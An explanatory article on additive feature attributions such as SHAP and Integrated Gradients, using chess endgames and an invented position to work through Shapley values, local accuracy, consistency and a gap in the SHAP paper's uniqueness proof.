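# Faithfulness and locality of additive explanations: what it means for per-feature attributions to add up to a model's output

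## Additive explanations, with a chess position as the example

An additive explanation gives each feature of a model's input, such as a column of a table or a piece on a chessboard, a number called its attribution. The attributions plus a fixed starting amount add up to the model's output for that input. Such explanations come from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complicated models understandable to people. The best-known family is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which bases its attributions on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group of players can win together.

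Chess is a good test case for additive explanations. A chess engine gives a whole position a single score, and players would like to know which pieces the score comes from. But a piece's worth depends on the other pieces around it, and an additive explanation has to represent that worth as one number.

### Two rooks against a queen

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) introduces the idea with a small endgame. White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4. Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's turn. The queen pins the rook on e4, which cannot move because any move would open the diagonal from the queen to White's king. The engine puts White's chances at 50%. When the rook on e3 is removed and everything else stays the same, the engine puts them at 27.7%.

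Engines usually give scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, with positive scores favouring White. Those scores have no upper limit, and a forced mate often gets some arbitrarily large number that would swamp any average. Spinnato therefore turns each score $s$ into a winning chance with a formula that Lichess, a chess website, based on real games:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

A level score gives 50%. One extra pawn gives White about 59%, and 27.7% corresponds to being roughly 2.6 pawns down.

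Three pieces can come off this board, since the kings have to stay, and each of the three is either on or off. That makes eight boards. Spinnato prints the engine's figure for every one of them:

| Pieces on the board besides the kings | White's winning chance |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| rook e3 | 98% |
| rook e4 | 98.3% |
| queen | 1.7% |
| rook e3, rook e4 | 99.7% |
| rook e3, queen | 28.3% |
| rook e4, queen | 27.7% |
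| rook e3, rook e4, queen | 50% |

The rook on e3 has more than one correct value, because what it adds depends on which other pieces are on the board. With only the kings present, adding the rook gains White 48 percentage points. With White's other rook also present and no queen, it adds only 1.4 points, because White was already winning. Against the queen alone it adds 26.6 points, and in the actual position it adds 22.3.

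### Features, coalitions and the additive form

Making the table required no knowledge of how the engine works. The method treats the engine as a black box, a function $f$ that takes a position and returns a number, and that one can query as often as one likes. Spinnato mainly used Stockfish, whose code anyone can read, but the method makes no use of that code. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly define the model as any function from inputs to real numbers, whether a deep network or a collection of decision trees.

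The features are the parts of the input that each receive an attribution, and somebody has to choose them. Spinnato chose all the pieces except the kings. The kings stay fixed because an engine cannot evaluate a board without them. Other information the engine needs, such as whose turn it is and who may still castle, also stays fixed. This choice limits what the explanation can express. For example, having the move can be worth a great deal in an endgame, but it gets no attribution because it is not a feature.

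A coalition is a set of features that count as present while the rest count as absent. The term comes from game theory, where the members of a coalition are people. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty one and the full one. The coalition value $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Each row of the table above shows one coalition and its value. On a chessboard, "absent" obviously means an empty square, but for a column like a person's age, someone has to decide what the model should receive instead, and different decisions give different coalition values.

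The value of the empty coalition is the base value, $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$, to which the attributions are added. For Spinnato it is 50%, because a position with only the two kings is a draw. When an application has no natural empty state, people often use the model's average output over some set of data.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, proposed treating the explanation as a small model in its own right. For an additive explanation that small model is

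$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z$ is a row of switches, one per feature, with $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Turning on a switch adds the same amount to $g$ whatever the other switches are doing. With all of them on, $g$ should return the model's actual output:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n$$

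Lundberg and Lee call this requirement local accuracy. When some switches are off, $g$ still gives a number for the reduced board, but local accuracy does not require that number to match the engine's.

Chess players have used an additive scheme since the 18th century, in which a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. White's two rooks total 10 and Black's queen 9, so White should be a pawn ahead, but the engine evaluates the position as equal. The traditional scheme gives a rook 5 points in every position, so its disagreement with the engine here is unsurprising. A local explanation assigns values that have to fit the engine's output for one position only, and new values are computed for the next position.

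Many methods explain a model by removing features, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes them all by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the results. Spinnato removes pieces from the board and measures White's winning chance, which settles the first two choices. The third is how to turn eight coalition values into three attributions.

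### A position with round numbers

This example uses an invented position with three removable pieces to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Values are in pawns, and positive values favor White. The white pieces A and B form an attacking line, which the black piece C blocks.

| Coalition (invented position) | Value in pawns |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 3 |
| C | −5 |
| A, B | 12 |
| A, C | −2 |
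| B, C | −2 |
| A, B, C | 1 |

White pieces A and B are worth 3 pawns each alone but 12 together, because the attack that requires both adds 6. When C faces only one of them, there is no attack to stop, so the separate values add up to 3 − 5 = −2. With all three on the board, C blocks the line of attack, which removes the extra 6 pawns and leaves 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. An additive explanation of the full position has to start from the base value of 0 and reach 1.

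One natural way to score each piece is to remove it from the full board and note the change. Stockfish has a display that works like this, which Tomasz Sobczyk added in 2021. His note on the change, which appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), describes removing the piece, evaluating the position, and putting the piece back. A piece's removal effect is the output with the piece minus the output without it, with all other pieces left in place. In the invented position, the removal effect of A is 3, since the value is 1 with A and −2 without it. It is also 3 for B, and for C it is 1 − 12 = −11. These effects are accurate, but they add up to −5, while the position is worth 1. The removal effect of C counts the whole lost attack against it, while the effects of A and B include none of the attack's value because C has already stopped it.

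### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule uses more boards than that. It starts with none of the features present, adds them one at a time, and records how much the value changes with each addition. It repeats this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all the orders.

Three pieces can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
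|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 9 | −11 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| B, A, C | 9 | 3 | −11 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** | **−7** |

In the first row, adding A to the empty board raises the value from 0 to 3. Adding B raises it to 12, a change of 9, and adding C lowers it to 1, a change of −11. Every row sums to 1 because its changes add up to the difference between the base value and the value of the full position. The averages, 4, 4 and −7, therefore also sum to 1.

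These averages don't match the change that A or C makes in any single order. A changes the value by 3 or 9, depending on which pieces are already there, and never by 4. Its average is 4 because it changes the value by 9 in the one order out of six where it arrives after B but before C and completes the attack, and by 3 in the other five. Likewise, C lowers White's evaluation by 5 or 11 pawns, never by 7. C blocks the attack in the full position, but the attack still affects all three attributions.

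Listing orders becomes tedious quickly, and the usual formula groups them by who came first:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out feature $i$. The bracket is the change that $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$: they can arrive in $|S|!$ different sequences, the features still to come can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences, and there are $n!$ orders altogether. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For A this gives

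$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(9) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(3) = 4$$

which agrees with the table.

The same weights settle the question about the rook on e3. Its four contributions were 48 points on the empty board, 1.4 beside the other rook, 26.6 against the queen alone and 22.3 in the actual position:

$$\phi_{e3} = \tfrac{1}{3}(48) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(26.6) + \tfrac{1}{3}(22.3) \approx 28$$

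The rook on e4 also comes to about 28 points and the queen to about −56, matching the attributions Spinnato reports. The base value and the output are both 50%, so the attributions have to sum to zero, and they do. More than half of the rook's 28 points come from a single board, the one where it stands alone with the two kings. White loses 22.3 points, not 28, if the rook is removed from the actual position. Spinnato warns that an attribution does not predict the effect of removing a piece, because it averages over many boards, most of them quite unlike the actual position.

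### From dividing money to explaining models

Shapley had people in mind when he defined the value, which belongs to cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve by acting together. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as having become a central concept in that field. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) explains it through players lining up in random order, and one of its examples is close to the attacking line of A and B. Some players own a right glove and some a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove for nothing. With one owner of each kind, both have a value of 50 cents. If a second owner of a right glove joins, left gloves become scarce, so the left-glove owner's value rises to about 67 cents and the two right-glove owners get about 17 cents each. A glove has no fixed price in this market, and the value accounts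 for this by averaging over the situations in which its owner might arrive.

Applying the rule to a model means replacing the players with features and the money with the model's output. Several researchers did this before SHAP. Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with explaining individual classifications by contributions that sum to the difference between the model's expected and actual outputs. Lundberg and Lee then showed that six existing methods shared the additive form, including three that already used Shapley's equations and others with no evident link to game theory. They also argued that, once the coalition values are fixed, only the Shapley value meets a short list of reasonable requirements. This argument contributed greatly to SHAP's reputation.

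The practical obstacle is the number of coalitions. Spinnato puts the manageable limit at around 14 pieces besides the kings, and explaining such a position takes about five minutes on a laptop. A game starts with 30 such pieces, which form more than a billion coalitions. Spinnato allows the engine a tenth of a second for each reduced board, so explaining the starting position would take over three years. The usual solution is to draw some orders at random and average the results. Sarpong and Commey note that this estimate is right on average and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

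## Attributions that add up to the output

Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to sum exactly to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee define additive explanations so that the sum need only approximate the output, and they introduce local accuracy as a separate requirement. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input, therefore counts as an additive explanation method even though its sum can differ from the model's output.

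A method has local accuracy only if its attributions add up exactly to the output for every model and every input. A single list of attributions that adds up is therefore weak evidence that the method has this property.

### One equation with several names

Game theorists call this property efficiency because the players divide everything the full group can win. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) identifies local accuracy with the efficiency axiom in H. Peyton Young's work on the Shapley value. Game theory usually sets the value of the empty coalition to zero, but a model normally has a nonzero output even when every feature is treated as absent. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) therefore includes this base value in the equation, so the attributions must sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

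The property has three more names in research on neural networks: "completeness" for Integrated Gradients, "summation-to-delta" for DeepLIFT and "conservation" for layer-wise relevance propagation. The first two methods divide up the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a chosen reference input, such as an all-black image. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the whole output, so its base value is zero.

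### Why Shapley values always add up

Take any order of the features, and let $S_k$ be the coalition of the first $k$ to arrive. The changes along the way sum to

$$[v(S_1) - v(S_0)] + [v(S_2) - v(S_1)] + \dots + [v(S_n) - v(S_{n-1})] = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the final value minus the starting value. For the order B, A, C in the invented position, the 3 and the 12 cancel in (3 − 0) + (12 − 3) + (1 − 12), leaving 1 − 0 = 1. Every order gives the same total, so the average over orders does too.

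This proof holds even if the coalition values are wrong. If the engine malfunctioned on one board and scored A and B without C at 1,000 pawns instead of 12, the Shapley values would become 168⅔ for A, 168⅔ for B and −336⅓ for C, which still sum to exactly 1.

The attributions add up even without averaging over every order of the features. One order gives a list that adds up, and so does the average of ten random ones. When someone estimates Shapley values by sampling whole orders, the exact sum is therefore no evidence that the sample was large enough.

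Whether the attributions add up to the output depends on how the contributions are averaged. The raw Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, gives equal weight to every coalition rather than to every order. In the invented position, it assigns 4.5 to A, 4.5 to B and −6.5 to C. These sum to 2.5, but the output is 1. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* notes that the Banzhaf value often ranks features much as the Shapley value does, and here the two rankings are the same.

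### How gradients can be made to add up

Neural networks allow an approach that takes less computation but requires access to their inner workings. A network's gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly. Multiplying each rate by the feature's distance from its reference value gives attributions in the units of the output. These add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the reference values if the model is linear, because its rates are the same everywhere, but generally not for other models.

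Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, give a one-feature example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero, although the feature raised the output by 1. Attributions can also sum to more than the output. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), with zero as the reference, both partial derivatives are 1, so the attributions sum to 2, while the output is 1.

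Integrated Gradients replaces the rate at the input by the average rate along the straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example the rate is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, as it should be. To see that this works in general, write $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the line. By the chain rule,

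$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $f(x) - f(x')$ and the right side into the sum of the attributions.

This is the telescoping argument with infinitely small steps. Switching features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time also traces a path from $x'$ to $x$, along the edges of a box instead of its diagonal. Sarpong and Commey point out that the total depends only on the path's endpoints, but how it is split between features depends on the route.

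A computer has to approximate the integral by adding up gradients at separate points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate it within 5%. A poor approximation can give the wrong sum, so they advise developers to compare the sum with the true difference and use more points if it is off.

DeepLIFT gets an exact total without an integral. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) calculate the difference between each neuron's activity on the actual input and its activity on the reference input. They then give each connection a multiplier, which is the first neuron's contribution to the second neuron's difference, divided by the first neuron's difference. Where a neuron takes a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. Where it applies a nonlinear function to a single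 number, the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input. In the one-feature example, this ratio is ½ for the function as a whole.

Suppose inputs $x_i$ feed neurons $y_j$, which feed the output $z$, and write $m$ for the multipliers and $\Delta$ for the differences. Then

$$\sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m_{ij}\,m_{jz} = \sum_j m_{jz} \sum_i m_{ij}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{jz}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta z$$

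The sum is exact at each neuron, so it is exact for the network.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards in a similar way, starting with the output itself. It divides all of each neuron's credit among the neurons that feed it, usually in proportion to what each sent forward. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that the attributions add up to the output except for the credit absorbed by the network's constant terms and by small numbers added to keep the divisions stable.

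Someone who can only get scores from a chess engine can't use any of these three methods. A rook is also either on the board or off it, with no values in between.

### Many lists pass

An explanation with $n$ features has $n$ unknown numbers, and local accuracy supplies one equation. Anyone can choose $n - 1$ of the attributions at will and set the last one to make the total right. All of these lists have local accuracy for the invented position, where the base value is 0 and the output is 1:

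| A | B | C | How the list arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −7 | Shapley values |
| 3 | 9 | −11 | changes in the single order A, B, C |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | everything goes to A |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | value of each piece alone with the kings |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | 2.2 | removal effects, divided by −5 |

The third list follows the rule "give everything to the first feature". This rule produces attributions that add up to the output for every model and every input, but it is useless as an explanation.

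The lone values 3, 3 and −5 add up to the position's value only because C's block happens to cancel exactly the 6 pawns that A and B gain together. Without C, the lone values of A and B sum to 6, but the position is worth 12.

The last list shows how forcing scores to add up can go wrong. The removal effects 3, 3 and −11 total −5, so scaling them to total 1 flips every sign. White's attackers now appear to hurt White, and the black piece that reduces White's advantage by 11 pawns gets the most credit for that advantage. When the scores are all positive, rescaling at least preserves their order. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) adds such a normalising step to a score whose total would otherwise be too high or too low.

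In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) warned that a decomposition can conserve the total without being unique or meaningful. In their counterexample, the model adds up one term per feature, and the decomposition divides the output in proportion to each term's absolute value. Every feature's attribution then has the same sign as the output, even if its term had the opposite sign.

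Established methods can also disagree on the attributions while agreeing on the total. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with zero as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½). Both total 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". DeepLIFT can produce either answer. Its simpler rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, and a second rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues designed to show that both inputs matter, splits the credit evenly.

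Local accuracy only requires the explanation to match the model at one input. The base value is correct by definition, and local accuracy doesn't constrain the explanation anywhere else. For example, without C on the board, the Shapley attributions of A and B predict 4 + 4 = 8 pawns for a position worth 12, which doesn't violate local accuracy. We need further properties, such as symmetry and consistency, to narrow down the possible lists of attributions.

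### Is an exact sum worth having?

The case for local accuracy is strongest when people use the output as an amount. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from a customer's credit history. If a premium is $300 above the base value, an explanation that accounts for $220 leaves $80 unexplained. Exact attributions also allow subtotals. For a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

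*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) goes further and calls efficiency the critical property for explaining models, because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study. On this view, people like SHAP mainly because it breaks a prediction into parts, and the Shapley weighting matters less than the choice of coalition values. That may well explain SHAP's appeal, but it isn't enough reason to trust the individual numbers, since giving everything to A also breaks the prediction into parts.

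The main objection is that importance may not be additive. *Feature Importance* (2023), which is about variables in statistical models, gives no clear reason to expect additivity, especially when variables interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also says that requiring additivity may distort the results when variables interact or are correlated. In the invented position, an additive explanation has no entry for the pair A and B, so it has to assign the 6 pawns from their attack to individual pieces. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C assign them to different pieces, and the sum is exact either way.

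A ceiling on the output causes a related problem. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that adds two inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the reference output. Inputs of 50 and 0 push the output almost to 1, and the first input gets the whole rise of 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, the output can hardly rise further, so each input gets 0.25, and the first input's attribution halves even though its value has doubled.

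Winning chances in chess have the same ceiling. In Spinnato's endgame, the rook on e3, alone with the two kings, raises the winning chance 48 percentage points above the base value of 50%. Adding the rook on e4 brings the total gain to 49.7 points, and each rook's Shapley value is about 25. The rook on e3 is no weaker, but the two rooks now split a gain that barely grew. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the total before it is converted to a probability. In chess, that would mean explaining centipawns, which brings back the arbitrary scores for forced mates.

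Some researchers deliberately give up the exact sum. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) drops the efficiency requirement so it can weight coalitions of different sizes differently. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) finds no strong argument for making completeness the "holy grail" of attribution and treats such axioms as choices. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue that a meaningful total is generally a poor fit for questions about how the output would change.

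Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that completeness is too restrictive. Many lists of attributions satisfy it alone, but far fewer do once irrelevant features must also get zero and the attributions of a sum of models must be the sums of their attributions. For smooth, nearly linear models, every method that meets all three requirements has to stay close to the gradient times the distance from the reference. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the requirement about sums of models and build attributions up from very simple functions.

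Not requiring completeness also has a drawback. In their introductory two-feature construction, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature is held fixed and the other varies. If a model outputs 1 for every input, each feature gets an attribution of 1, although neither affects the output. Completeness would have required the two attributions to sum to zero.

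## Consistency and the claim that only one attribution qualifies

The main requirements that SHAP's supporters add to local accuracy are missingness, symmetry and consistency. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee mistakenly claimed the same result without symmetry.

### Missingness, symmetry and consistency

Missingness applies to features that the explained input lacks. If $z$ is the row of switches that describes the actual input, then

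$$z_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

If an explanation of a chess position treats the 30 pieces other than the kings as features, and White has already lost the queen, White's queen must get an attribution of zero. All six methods that Lundberg and Lee brought together already satisfy this requirement.

Symmetry compares two features of the same model. If swapping one for the other never changes a coalition's value, they get the same attribution:

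$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\}) \ \text{ for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\} \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = \phi_j$$

In the invented position, A and B are interchangeable in this sense because the value is 3 with either one alone and −2 with either one together with C. Both have a Shapley value of 4.

Consistency compares the same feature in two models, whose coalition values are $v$ and $v'$:

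$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \ \ge\ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ \text{ for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$$

For example, if adding a certain rook raises the new version of a chess engine's evaluation by at least as much as it raised the old version's, whatever else is on the board, the rook's attribution must not fall. Game theorists call this property strong monotonicity.

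If a feature has the same effects in both models, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two attributions must be equal. A feature's attribution can therefore depend only on its own effects on the coalitions. This weaker condition, called marginality, is enough for most of the arguments below.

### More reliance on cough, less credit for it

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed how a popular method can break consistency, using two small decision trees that score a patient's risk from two symptoms, fever and cough. The first tree outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second outputs 10 more than the first for anyone with a cough, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

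The explained patient has both symptoms. When a symptom counts as absent, the coalition value is the model's average output over patients who match on the other symptom:

| Symptoms in the coalition | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 25 |
| fever | 40 | 45 |
| cough | 40 | 50 |
| fever, cough | 80 | 90 |

In the first tree, cough adds 20 points on its own and 40 after fever. In the second, it adds 25 and 45, so its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Fever adds 20 points on its own and 40 after cough in both trees, so its Shapley value stays at 30.

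The Saabas method, an older way to explain a single output of a tree, follows the patient's path down from the top. At each split, it credits the change in the average output to the feature that the tree splits on. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, and the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. The second tree splits on cough first because cough has become more informative. Its average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Both lists of attributions add up exactly, but cough has lost credit although the model relies on it more, and fever's credit has doubled although its effects are the same as before.

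The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order of features changes with the tree. Lundberg and colleagues blame its use of a single order, but a single order doesn't cause inconsistency if it is the same for every model. With fever first in both trees, cough would get 40 in the first and 45 in the second.

Two common measures of a feature's importance over a whole dataset have the same problem. Gain is the total reduction in prediction error from a feature's splits. With squared error, cough's gain falls from 800 to 625. Split count is the number of splits that use a feature, and cough's falls from two to one.

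Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to split the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This supports symmetry, since fever and cough are interchangeable in that tree. It doesn't test consistency, which would require asking people about both trees.

### Young's theorem

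H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies local accuracy, symmetry and consistency. The theorem takes the coalition values as given, so it doesn't help decide what should count as a feature's absence.

The Shapley value qualifies. The changes it averages add up to the same total along every order, which gives local accuracy. The weights in its formula depend only on the size of a coalition, which gives symmetry. They are also positive, so larger effects can't produce a smaller average, which gives consistency.

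The harder part is to show that no other rule qualifies. *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* (Casajus and Kohl, 2012), a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof based on interaction effects. An interaction effect is the part of a coalition's value that the smaller coalitions within it don't account for. In the invented position, the effects are 3 for A, 3 for B and −5 for C. The pair A and B has an effect of 6 from the attack, and the three pieces together have an effect of −6 because C blocks it. Every other effect is zero. A coalition's value is the sum of all the effects within it, so the full position is worth 3 + 3 − 5 + 6 − 6 = 1.

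Now take any rule that satisfies the three requirements and ask what it must give A. The argument starts with an artificial model that has only one interaction effect and adds the others step by step:

| Interaction effects in the model | Output | Attributions the rule must give |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together: −6 | −6 | A −2, B −2, C −2 |
| also A and B together: 6 | 0 | A 1, B 1, C −2 |
| also A alone: 3 | 3 | A 4, B 1, C −2 |
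| also B alone: 3, and C alone: −5 | 1 | A 4 |

In the first row, the three pieces are interchangeable, so symmetry and local accuracy give each a third of −6, or −2. The second row adds an effect that is the same with or without C, so C's own effects are unchanged and, by consistency, C still gets −2. A and B are interchangeable and split the remaining 2 equally, getting 1 each. The third row doesn't change B's or C's effects, so they keep 1 and −2, and local accuracy leaves 4 for A. The last row adds effects that don't involve A, so A still gets 4, its Shapley value. Similar sequences of rows determine the attributions for B and C.

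The general proof uses induction on the number of nonzero interaction effects. If there are none, all the features are interchangeable and their attributions add up to zero, so each gets zero. Otherwise, if a feature is missing from at least one effect, deleting the effects that don't involve it leaves a simpler model in which its attribution must be the same, and the induction hypothesis already determines that attribution. Any features that belong to every effect are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of the remainder.

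Young's earlier working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), used a slightly different induction, which starts from a model in which all features are interchangeable and subtracts amounts from it. Young did this because the paper considered only games in which separate groups never lose by joining forces. Chess positions often break that rule. In the invented position, A and B together are worth 12 and C alone is worth −5, but all three together are worth 1, which is less than the sum of 7. The theorem also holds without the restriction. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives another proof that covers every game, again by linking games in a chain.

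All these proofs depend on models that nobody uses. For example, no chess engine gives −6 to one board and exactly 0 to every smaller one. The theorem shows which attributions a rule must give if it meets the requirements for every conceivable model, including these.

### The premise missing from the SHAP paper

Lundberg and Lee listed Young's premises correctly, including symmetry, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner to the SHAP paper. Their 2017 theorem instead assumes local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They added missingness to carry the result over from games to explanations, and dropped symmetry because they believed it followed from consistency.

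It doesn't follow, as van Batenburg (2025) showed with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The invented position is enough to build a version of the counterexample. If we always add the pieces in the order A, B, C and give each piece the change it makes, the attributions are 3, 9 and −11.

This rule satisfies local accuracy, and it satisfies missingness if it skips absent features and gives them zero. It is also consistent for every pair of models. For example, B's attribution is always B's effect when it joins A, so if B's effect is at least as large in a second model for every coalition, B's attribution is at least as large there too. But the rule gives one of A and B three times as much as the other, even though the two features are interchangeable.

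Van Batenburg removes features in a fixed order, which gives the same attributions as adding them in the reverse order. In the thesis's example, two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, so the first one removed gets 2 and the second gets 1.

An online comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, makes the same objection in a more general form. Any weighted average of the orders satisfies the 2017 conditions, as long as the weights are fixed, add up to 1 and are never negative. Give weight $p$ to the order B, A, C, in which A completes the attack, and weight $q$ to the order A, B, C, in which B does. The attributions in the invented position are then

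$$\phi_A = 3 + 6p, \qquad \phi_B = 3 + 6q, \qquad \phi_C = -5 - 6(p+q)$$

The Shapley value has $p = q = \tfrac{1}{6}$, but the 2017 conditions equally allow A to get anything from 3 to 9.

Both the thesis and the comment trace the error to the same step in Lundberg and Lee's supplementary proof, which swaps the names of two features. Consistency compares a feature's attribution in one model with the same feature's attribution in another, not the attributions of different features. The swap is valid only if the features' names can't affect their attributions, which is the kind of assumption the proof was supposed to avoid.

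Van Batenburg found further problems with absent features. Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition covers every coalition, including those with features that the input lacks. If symmetry also covers these coalitions, it can contradict the other requirements. Suppose an input has feature 1 but not feature 2, and the coalition values are 0 for neither, 1 for either alone and 2 for both. Missingness gives feature 2 an attribution of zero, so symmetry gives feature 1 zero as well, but local accuracy requires the attributions to sum to 1. The formula printed in the theorem also uses the wrong weights. In van Batenburg's example, with two of three features present, it gives each of the two an attribution of ½, but their attributions should sum to 2.

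The repaired theorem applies symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input and to coalitions of those features. With these changes, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency. To prove this, van Batenburg subtracts the base value from every coalition value, which turns the model into a game among the present features. Van Batenburg then shows that a consistent explanation can depend only on that game and applies Young's theorem. The proof assumes that different coalitions always produce different inputs, so that some model exists for every possible set of coalition values.

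The error does not change the Shapley values, but it undermines Lundberg and Lee's conclusion, repeated in the 2018 paper on trees, that every method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

### Why treat interchangeable features alike?

The comment on SHAP's uniqueness gives a reason to drop symmetry. Doctors who suspect a broken arm almost always examine it before ordering an X-ray. The examination can change their estimate a great deal, but it would add little after the X-ray. The Shapley value gives equal weight to both orders, so it may understate how useful examinations are in practice.

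In the comment's second example, an analyst estimates the chance that a health worker has COVID-19 from a fever, the lack of a cough and a positive swab test. The estimate is 10% with no information and 98% with all three facts. Fever's Shapley value is about 7 percentage points. If the swab result is always added last, fever gets 10 points, because it raises the estimate by that much whether it is added before or after the lack of a cough.

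Unequal weights make sense for someone deciding which checks are worth doing, but they bring in facts about how people collect evidence, which are not in the model. There seems to be no reason to prefer one order over another when describing the model alone.

Chess has no natural order either, since nobody sets up a position by adding pieces and evaluating at each step. But symmetry matters more than the example of A and B suggests. A rule that adds White's pieces first, in random order, and then Black's gives 6 to A, 6 to B and −11 to C. This rule is consistent and treats A and B alike. It can violate symmetry only if a white piece and a black piece are interchangeable, which will hardly ever happen in a real position, because a white piece normally helps White and a black piece normally hurts White.

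The two rules differ in how they divide the 6 pawns that White loses when C blocks the attack. The Shapley value subtracts 2 pawns from each of the three pieces, and the other rule subtracts all 6 from C. The equal division comes from the artificial model in the first row of the proof, where the three pieces are interchangeable. A chess player could reasonably doubt that this model should decide how to divide the loss from a block, and could reject the Shapley value while still treating A and B equally.

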